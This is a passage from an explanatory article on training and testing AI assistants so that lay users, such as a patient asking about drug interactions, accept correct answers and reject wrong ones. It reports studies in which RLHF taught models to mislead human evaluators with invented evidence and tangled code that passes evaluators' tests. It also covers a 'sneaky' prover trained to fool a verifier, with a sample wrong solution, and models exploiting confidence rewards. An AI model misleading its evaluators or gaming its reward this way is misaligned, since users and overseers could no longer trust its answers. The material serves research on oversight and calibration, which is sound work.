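The answer drafted for the patient starts with the conclusion, gives the assistant's confidence in it, and cites a line in the leaflet. A developer could instruct a model to do all of this, but the model can follow those instructions just as well when it is wrong. To make correct answers easier to accept without doing the same for wrong ones, the developer has to change what training rewards.

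### Training on approval

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This works well when people can tell good answers from bad ones, but when they can't, an answer can earn a high score just by looking right.

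Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices. The other wrote code to solve programming puzzles. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each output came from before or after RLHF.

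The reading model went through RLHF twice, once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests. The last column of the table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

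| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it was wrong. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full test set. The program the model wrote for the same puzzle before RLHF passed 58.3%, but was clear enough for evaluators to find the mistake.

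The researchers also tried rewarding correctness alone, and had people judge outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on approval. But overall approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, only the choice of answer earned a reward, so the arguments remained unconvincing and evaluators often chose "not sure". A model trained this way could give the patient the right answer about the two medicines without convincing them.

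Part of the result for RLHF probably comes from mistakes in the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut off the passages during training, leaving too little text to work out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in training. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

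The experiment is therefore weak evidence about RLHF when the model and the raters have the information they need. It may be more relevant to questions like the patient's, because a patient who rates an answer about liver enzymes is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the passage. Even then, the harm isn't certain. When Chandna and colleagues took the missing text away again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose.

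### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

A developer could instead reward checkability, or legibility as some papers call it, which is how reliably a less capable reader can accept a correct solution and reject a wrong one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school word problems (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024).

One model trained only for correctness became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. As training continued, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

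Their remedy is a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover's instructions randomly assign it a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it should write a solution that the verifier accepts, but the solution should be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

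Ideally, training would produce a prover and a verifier that meet two conditions:

- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

A verifier could easily meet the completeness condition alone by accepting every solution, or the soundness condition alone by rejecting every solution. If the verifier were a user, completeness would rule out underreliance (rejecting correct answers) and soundness would rule out overreliance (accepting wrong ones). Real models only come close to meeting either condition. Nobody can try every possible wrong solution, so Kirchner and colleagues tested soundness by training new sneaky provers to attack the verifier.

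Training goes in rounds:

1. The researchers collect equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, at first from the original prover. They train the verifier to score the correct ones higher.
2. They train the prover against this verifier, in both roles, using a separate set of problems.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, including the wrong ones that fooled it, and start again with fresh copies of both models.

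The prover's reward depends on its role. Let s be how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. A solution with an above-average score earns the following:

| | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful role | s | −s |
| Sneaky role | −s | s |

Any other solution earns −1, so the helpful prover loses a point even for a correct solution if it doesn't convince the verifier. The sneaky prover's role is to expose the verifier's weaknesses so that the next verifier can learn to avoid them.

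One late example shows how small the sneaky prover's errors became. Two flatmates want to split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution correctly adds up the room areas but then states that 1,150/400 is 3.25, rounds this up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100. The division gives 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each should pay $75. Someone who checked only whether the method made sense would probably miss the error.

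In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and the helpful prover solved more problems. The researchers then had 75 people judge solutions, again with 45 seconds for each, and collected about 16,000 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately. They judged its solutions from the last round as well as those from the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics but solved far fewer problems.

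The human evidence on soundness is weaker. The wrong solutions in that test were the helpful prover's own mistakes. Only a pilot study with ten people used the sneaky prover's solutions, and they judged these less accurately in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. But the sneaky solutions plausibly did become harder for people to catch, since the verifier, unlike the people, had trained on earlier tricks.

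The judges could do the arithmetic and were only short of time, but another hour with an argument about CYP3A4 would not help the patient much.

The verifier's size matters too. The training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When the verifier was much smaller, the prover produced nonsense. When it was as large as the prover, it didn't get harder to fool and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't judge the solutions at all, while a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They say different training settings might have fixed both problems.

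### Solving first and explaining afterwards

The helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

The loss of accuracy is large. Out of 100 problems, the number of correct answers falls from 80 to 60, and the number of wrong ones doubles from 20 to 40. If users accepted 75% of the more accurate model's correct answers, they would have to accept all of the clearer model's correct answers to end up with the same 60. They would also have to accept its wrong answers at most half as often to avoid making more mistakes than with the more accurate model.

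One likely cause is that the prover worked out its answer in the same solution it showed the verifier, so training it to write for a weak reader may also have limited how it could reason. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer and another to justify it.

Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue for a wrong one. Training alternates between the translator and the verifier, as in the older game.

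| Model | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator together | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the older method is less reliable because, as Kim and Lee point out, their version of that method did no separate reasoning before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score. The models were also very small by 2026 standards, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier.

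They also didn't run a human study. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but a short, structured solution can still be hard to judge. The experiment shows that a separate translator can avoid the loss of accuracy, but not that people can check the result.

The word "faithful" could also mislead, because here it means only that the translation keeps the solver's answer, not that it describes how the solver reached it. The solver was wrong 43% of the time, and in those cases the faithful translator has to present a wrong answer. The reward penalizes it for making a wrong answer especially convincing, but penalizes a translation with a below-average score even more. The translator therefore has no clear incentive to make wrong answers look doubtful. An assistant might do better if its translator could report that it had found no checkable argument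 for the answer.

Still, this division of labour would suit the patient's question. The solver could reason about enzymes and doses in whatever way worked best, and the translator could then present the leaflet entry.

### A reward for honest confidence

A checkable argument doesn't show how sure the assistant is, and ordinary training does little to reward a model for stating its confidence honestly. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, regardless of how certain the model sounds, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

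A small change to the reward fixes this in theory. The model states a confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with its answer. It still earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but loses the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. A correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is correct with probability p, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

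To find the best q, take the derivative with respect to q:

2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q = 2(p − q).

The model earns the highest average reward when its stated confidence, q, equals its true probability of being right, p. Raising q increases the average reward when q is below p and decreases it when q is above p. If the model has an 80% chance of being right, its reward averages 0.64 when it says 80%, 0.60 when it says 100% and 0.55 when it says 50%.

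The average reward can also be written as p² − (p − q)². When the model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be correct. Training therefore rewards the model both for giving its best answer and for being honest about its confidence. With the squared penalty alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

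Other rewards that seem just as reasonable can fail in this way. Suppose a correct answer given with confidence q earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). For any given answer, the model still does best by stating the true probability. But if its best answer has a 50% chance of being right, it averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would score close to 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong, with a confidence near 0%. The wrong answer scores better whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards avoid the problem. In its experiments, some models trained on unsafe rewards learned to exploit them on certain questions, while the safe rewards resisted this.

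Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the squared-error version. They used 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and science. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

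| Test questions | Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Similar to training | Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | Correctness and confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward made the model's confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy. Instructions alone helped much less. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on similar questions fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

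But on unfamiliar kinds of questions, the confidence of the model trained with the new reward was still off by an average of 21 percentage points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. An assistant trained this way on trivia would still need testing on questions about drug interactions.

### Whose decisions does the reward reflect?

The squared-error reward can also be derived from the decisions of a hypothetical population of users whose thresholds for accepting an answer, t (the L/(B + L) used earlier), are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each user's payoffs are scaled so that accepting a correct answer gains 2(1 − t) and accepting a wrong one loses 2t.

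If the model states a confidence of q, every user with a threshold below q accepts the answer. Integrating over those users gives a gain of 2q − q², or 1 − (1 − q)², for a correct answer and a loss of q² for a wrong one. These are the rewards above. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives this reward by averaging over thresholds.

The derivation also shows a weakness in the reward, which gives little weight to users who need to be almost certain before acting. The patient needs to be 99% sure before taking both medicines, but only one in a hundred of these imagined users has a threshold that high. If a model is right 98% of the time but says it is 99.5% sure, its average reward falls by only about 0.0002. Training would therefore do little to correct this error, even though it could lead the patient to take both medicines.

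A developer can choose a reward that gives more weight to users with high thresholds. Tan and colleagues include one that gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. As with the squared-error reward, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence, but the same overstatement reduces the reward by more than 50 times as much. In their experiments, rewards of this kind tended to make models less confident than the squared-error reward did. For a medical assistant that reassures people, too little confidence is probably a safer error than too much.

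Later work has tried to give models better information about their chances of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as at the end. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a model attempt each question several times and estimates its chance of being right from the share of attempts that succeed. If that share were the only target, right and wrong attempts at a question would get the same confidence, so the method adjusts the target for each attempt to help the model tell them apart.

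### Training on how a reader responds

Even a well-calibrated number helps only if readers understand it, and they also respond to the answer's tone and length. Two methods from 2024 therefore base the reward on what a reader does after reading the answer.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used one model as a speaker and another as a listener. The speaker gave ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and the listener decided whether to accept each one. The researchers told the listener to ignore what it knew and blanked out the answer itself, so that it had to go by the wording. They then ranked the results:

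1. A correct answer that the listener accepted, or a wrong one that it rejected.
2. A correct answer that the listener rejected.
3. A wrong answer that the listener accepted.

Training made the speaker more likely to write like its higher-ranked answers and less likely to write like its lower-ranked ones.

Five people then judged the model's answers to 100 questions from before and after training, and the researchers left out questions whose answers the judges already knew. Before training, the judges accepted 31 of 37 correct answers and 32 of 42 wrong ones. Afterwards, they accepted 30 of 37 correct answers and 17 of 41 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from 51% to 36%. Good presentation should produce this pattern, although five people is a very small test. Some of the improvement probably came from the model saying that it didn't know.

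The trained model hedged more on wrong answers, and gave more detail and sounded more authoritative on correct ones. The tone could be unpleasant. When asked in which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the model answered "December", gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason and claimed 100% confidence.

The ranking also treats accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a correct one. That suits a reassurance that two medicines are safe to take together, but not a warning against combining them. A medical assistant would need a ranking that depends on what the user would do if they accepted the answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking may not suit every use.

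Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, extended the idea to whole paragraphs. They ask the model to write a paragraph about the subject of a trivia question. A reader then sees the paragraph and the question, and gives a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the true answer. If that probability is 80%, the reward is ln 0.8 = −0.22, and if it is 10%, the reward is −2.30. When the model is unsure, it does better to mention several possibilities and how likely each one is than to assert one.

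Using a logarithm in the reward gave the model a reason to answer badly when it was scored on stated confidence, but it doesn't here. The earlier reward depended on whether the model's own answer was right, and the model could remove that uncertainty by giving an answer that was certainly wrong. Here the true answer doesn't depend on what the model writes, so a misleading paragraph can only lower the reward.

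The model must also learn roughly how confident to be. Band and colleagues first had it write many paragraphs in response to the same request. Another model summarized them, stating a level of confidence in each claim based on the share of paragraphs that made it. They then trained the first model to imitate these summaries, before the training with readers.

Band and colleagues used small models to simulate readers during training, because having people read every paragraph would have been slow and expensive. When people later read the trained model's paragraphs, their forecasts were much better calibrated than when they read paragraphs from a model trained only to be factual, and at least as accurate. In tests with simulated readers, the improvement carried over to biomedical questions and biographies.

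Tan and colleagues describe a more recent method, developed by Zhang and colleagues in 2026, that attaches a confidence level to every sentence and rewards each one separately. This could teach an assistant to mark its confidence in each claim.

### Known answers and simulated readers

All of these methods need training questions with known answers. Without them, the developer can't tell whether the helpful prover should be rewarded, whether a confidence of 80% was too high, or whether the listener should have accepted the answer. Official leaflets could supply many of the answers about drug interactions, though the model would also learn any mistakes in them. There is no known answer for the patient with the rare tumour.

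A developer can train on questions with known answers and hope that the habits carry over to questions without them. The evidence for this is mixed. Damani's model was much less well calibrated on new kinds of questions, while the improvement that Band and colleagues found held when the questions changed from trivia to biomedicine. Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of mathematics problems, so they couldn't test whether checkability would carry over to other problems. All of these tests used questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have scored the responses.

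A model that stands in for the reader may also make different mistakes from a person. After the LACIE training, the simulated listener accepted only 55% of correct answers, down from 76%, while people accepted almost as many as before. That difference was fortunate, but others could be harmful. A simulated reader may well take "75%" to mean a 75% chance that the answer is correct, whereas some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a percentage to be the share of the answer that was accurate. And if longer explanations don't sway the simulated reader as they swayed the people in Steyvers's experiment, training won't teach the model to keep its explanations short.

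The developer could make the stand-in more realistic by training it on laypeople's actual decisions to accept or reject answers, including their mistakes. But a model that predicts which answers people will accept is very similar to the reward model in ordinary RLHF. If the developer rewarded the assistant for acceptance alone, a more realistic stand-in would teach the assistant to mislead people more effectively. The reward also has to depend on whether the answer is correct, so that the assistant is rewarded when the stand-in accepts a right answer and penalized when the stand-in accepts a wrong one.

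## How can one test whether an assistant does this well?

An assistant that does well with simulated readers may still mislead people. To find out, researchers have to show its answers to people who can't verify them, and count how many of the correct answers and how many of the wrong ones those people accept. The researchers must know which answers are correct.

### Non-experts, a model and experts

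Choosing participants is hard because the experiment partly measures their own knowledge if they can work out the answer alone, but every explanation may look the same to them if they know nothing about the subject. Palod and colleagues chose high school graduates and difficult exam problems to avoid both extremes. Researchers can also take people who could work out the answer and give them too little time or information to do so.

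*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposes a more general setup called sandwiching, which uses a model that is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than a group of experts. The less capable group tries to get results from the model that match the experts' judgement. The experts don't help, and they assess the results at the end. For drug interactions, patients would work with the assistant and pharmacists would grade the results.

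Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simpler version. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and the researchers used questions with known answers in place of the experts. One set of questions came from exams in many subjects. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes to read a story and answer questions about it.

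| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but each task had only five participants. The researchers dropped one from each task because that person did better alone than the model. People also accepted some confident false claims. When the participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

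Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a less impressive explanation for the exam results. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the others. A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. If people knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, they would score about 57% alone. If they copied the model instead of guessing, and it was right on 57.2% of those questions, they would score

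0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%,

which is almost exactly what they scored. The same calculation for the stories gives about 72%, somewhat below the actual result. Participants there could ask the model for a quotation and look for it in the story, which may explain the difference. The calculation is generous to the model, which was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard. Still, it shows that a team can beat both its members without anyone spotting a mistake. The patient, who knows none of the answers, wouldn't gain anything this way.

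In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

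Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success with people checking facts. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. That study covered one kind of task, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sets out to test whether such gains carry over to others, such as reading long documents and applying specialist knowledge.

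Sandwiching requires someone who can mark the answers, and nobody can mark the answer given to the patient with the rare tumour. Cotra hoped that if a method had worked in several fields, for people at several levels of ability, it would keep working after a model overtook the best experts. Researchers can test part of this by checking whether a method's benefit shrinks as the questions get harder and the models get stronger.

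### Measures that disagree

The simplest measures are the share of correct answers that people accept, the share of wrong answers they accept, and the accuracy of their final decisions. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two more, which require participants to answer before they see the AI's advice:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the right answer, out of those in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
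- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person keeps the right answer, out of those in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because someone who keeps their answer may not be relying on the AI.

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 900 right. Participants guess first, are right half the time, and keep any guess that the assistant agrees with. The invented figures below compare an assured style with a cautious one. In the last row, accepting a correct answer gains 1 unit, accepting a wrong one loses 9, and rejecting an answer gains nothing.

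| Measure | Assured style | Cautious style |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 85% | 65% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 82.5% | 75.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 30% | 70% |
| Total gain | 45 units | 135 units |

The assured style leads to more accurate decisions, although a person who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time, more often than either group. The cautious style does better on the sum of the two reliance measures. It also earns more in total, but only because wrong answers lose so much here. The assured style would earn more if a wrong answer lost less than 4.5 times what a correct one gained.

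Real experiments produce similar conflicts. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. A reader who saw only the overall score might think explanations had helped people catch mistakes.

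*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that some researchers add the two sides of reliance, some take their ratio and others keep them separate. A ratio can give a useless presentation a high score. If people accept 10% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the ratio is 2. If they accept 90% and 60%, it is only 1.5, although most people with a harmless question would prefer the second result. Another common measure, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction, is how often people who initially disagree with the AI change their answer to match it. It doesn't account for whether the AI was right, so a more persuasive assistant can raise it just by misleading more people.

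Schemmer's measures work badly for a patient who starts with only a guess. A patient who chose an answer by coin toss and never changed it would get a perfect score for relative self-reliance without recognizing any of the assistant's mistakes. The two acceptance rates are therefore easier to interpret.

### Comparing users with an ideal user

Guo and colleagues separate accepting too many answers from accepting the wrong ones. They first calculate what an ideal user would earn from the same information, and what a user would earn by either always following the AI or never following it, whichever earns more. The difference is the most a user could gain by judging each case separately.

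They then imagine an ideal user who has to accept as many answers as the real users did. If this user earns less than an unrestricted ideal user, the difference is the loss from accepting too many or too few answers. Any further loss by the real users comes from choosing the wrong answers to accept.

Suppose the assistant labels fifty answers "98%" and fifty "62%", with the same payoffs as before. An ideal user accepts only the "98%" answers and earns 40 units. A real user accepts 45 of those and 15 of the others, and on average loses 6 units. An ideal user who had to accept 60 answers would take all fifty of the "98%" answers and ten of the others, and earn 12 units. The real user therefore lost 28 units by accepting too many answers and another 18 by choosing the wrong ones to accept. This user would have done better to reject every answer, which earns 0.

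What a developer should fix can depend on whether people accept too many answers or misjudge which ones to accept. Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment on law school admission questions and suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed it and found that people did accept too many answers, but that this did little harm. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept, so a general warning to be careful would probably have helped very little.

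In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing by combining their judgement with the AI's. No way of presenting the AI's answers could have scored well on this measure. Researchers can avoid this problem by estimating the possible gain before they recruit anyone.

For the patient, the tester also has to decide what an ideal user could know. An ideal user with a pharmacist's training would spot the mistakes in an explanation about liver enzymes, and any real patient would look careless by comparison. A fairer standard is an ideal layperson, who can't judge the pharmacology but makes the best use of the stated confidence, the assumptions and the leaflet.

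### Satisfaction and trust

Asking people whether they trust the assistant or found it helpful would be much easier, and 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis collected ratings of some kind. But ratings can miss a large change in behaviour. When Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, highlighting the words behind the AI's advice raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Self-reported trust hardly changed, at 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it.

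Sun found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they agreed with its advice, which means their self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement.

Even a perfect measure of trust wouldn't show whether the trust was deserved. A patient who is told that two medicines are safe to take together may rate the answer highly because it is quick and convenient, whether or not it is true. In the exam experiment, readers most often found the one-sided explanation helpful, although it led them to accept the largest number of wrong answers. Ratings and interviews are better for explaining a result, such as why readers misunderstood a percentage, than for deciding which presentation works best.

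### Can weaker models stand in for people?

A developer can test far more answers by using weaker models as readers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied how useful reasoning traces are to such readers. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests.

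Their main measure, transfer utility, uses traces that led to correct answers. The researchers cut a trace off at various points, show the first part to a weaker model and let it finish the problem. The trace's score is how often the weaker model reaches the right answer, averaged over the cut-off points. They used two weaker models, with about 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, and both produced much the same ranking of the 12 stronger models.

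More accurate models tended to write traces that helped the weaker models less. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for length. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 for transfer utility, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, came first. The correlation is only about −0.17 when calculated from the models' overall rankings, so the pattern is weak and seems to depend on how one combines the results. It doesn't show that accurate models have to be hard to follow.

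Transfer utility also differs from checkability, because a trace that helps a reader finish a correct solution may not help them reject a wrong one. Roytburg and colleagues therefore asked weak models to judge whether traces were correct. In mathematics, the share of traces flagged as wrong that really were wrong correlated strongly with transfer utility, at 0.90 when the researchers had inserted the mistakes. On the logic puzzles, flags were also more often justified when transfer utility was higher, but the weak models didn't catch more of the mistakes. On the science questions, higher transfer utility brought no benefit after adjusting for length. The researchers think this is because the weak models lacked the facts they needed, as the patient does with clarithromycin.

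Roytburg and colleagues warn that what helps a weak model may not help a person. For example, longer traces had much higher transfer utility, but longer explanations only made the people in Steyvers's experiment more confident. Testing with a weak model also can't show whether a person would get bored, worry about their health or not bother to open a leaflet. The readers in prover-verifier games have the same limitations.

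Weak models are still useful for finding explanations that skip steps or contain mistakes that a simple reader can catch. Before relying on them to compare presentations, a developer could try them on formats already tested on people. The models' acceptance rates should match people's for correct answers and for wrong answers separately, since a model could match the overall rate while being much harder to fool than a person.

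### How many judgements does a test need?

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new presentation reduces acceptance of wrong answers from 55% to 47%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power), and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The usual formula for the number of independent judgements in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

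where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2491) / 0.0064 ≈ 610.

This counts only judgements of wrong answers. Judgements of correct answers can't show whether people catch mistakes.

Researchers need more judgements if each person gives several, because a trusting person will tend to accept them all. If each person judges m wrong answers, and r measures how alike one person's judgements are, the total rises by a factor of

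1 + (m − 1)r.

If each person judges four wrong answers, and assuming r = 0.2, the factor is 1.6. Each group then needs about 976 judgements, from 244 people.

Palod and colleagues had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group. Even if all of these had been independent, the study would have had only about a 21% chance of detecting a fall from 55% to 47%. The observed difference would have to be about 14 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result would overstate a true difference of 8 points.

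Small groups are common in this field. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants, often divided among several groups. But recruiting more people doesn't make up for using too few questions. A thousand judgements of one wrong dose can show precisely how people react to that mistake, but not how they would react to others. Warren and colleagues' large study of confidence labels used only three questions.

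### A test for the medicine assistant

A developer could start with 400 questions about medicines whose answers appear in official leaflets, and have pharmacists confirm the answers. The questions should be hard enough that the assistant gets about 40 wrong. The assistant's own mistakes are better than invented ones, because a strong model's real mistakes may be subtler. Using easier questions and adding more wrong answers would be misleading, because a statement such as "I'm right 98 times out of 100" would then be false within the test, and readers who believed it would look gullible.

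Each of the 400 answers would appear in four versions: alone, with its measured accuracy, with that accuracy and the exact place to look in the leaflet, and with arguments on both sides. Each participant would see only one version throughout, so that one didn't affect how they read another. Replacing the medicines' names with invented ones would stop participants from acting on wrong answers at home or looking up the answers outside the test.

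With 244 people for each version, the developer would need 976 people, plus extras to cover dropouts. Each would judge 40 randomly chosen answers, about four of them wrong, over four weekly sessions. Palod and colleagues made half their answers wrong because rare mistakes are hard to study. An error rate of 10% needs more participants but is closer to ordinary use. A smaller group could see the same answers mixed so that half are wrong, to test whether acceptance rates depend on how often the assistant errs.

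The payments should reflect what is at stake. For answers saying that two medicines are safe together, participants could gain 10p for accepting a correct answer, lose 90p for accepting a wrong one, and get nothing for rejecting either. With one answer in ten wrong, people who accepted everything would average

0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 90p = 0,

the same as people who rejected everything. Participants could therefore come out ahead on average only by telling some of the right answers from the wrong ones. A starting balance would prevent anyone from owing money. Warnings need a separate test in which ignoring a correct one loses 90p and heeding a mistaken one loses 1p, because a presentation that makes people healthily sceptical of reassurances could make them ignore warnings.

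Participants would first decide from the answer alone. They could then open the leaflet for free or pay 5p to ask a pharmacist, and change their decision. The researchers would record which checks people made, how long they took and whether their decisions improved. The results should include people who never check, because many users won't check either. Asking for a decision first may make people more reluctant to change it, so a small comparison group could have the checks available from the start.

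The weekly sessions would show whether people learn when to trust the assistant. Raees and Papangelis found that few studies have examined how reliance develops over time. Feedback should be incomplete, as it is in everyday life, so participants might learn the outcome of three answers in ten. Even full feedback may not teach them much. Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every question, and participants' average accuracy rose by only 0.7% from the first half of their work with the model to the second.

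Each version would get only about 244 judgements of wrong answers per week, enough to detect a change of roughly 13 points between the first week and the last. The researchers could add a fifth session in which the assistant became much less accurate on one kind of question, such as children's doses, and its stated accuracy fell to match. People who had learned to use the stated accuracy should become more cautious about those questions. People who had only learned that the assistant was usually right would probably go on accepting its answers.
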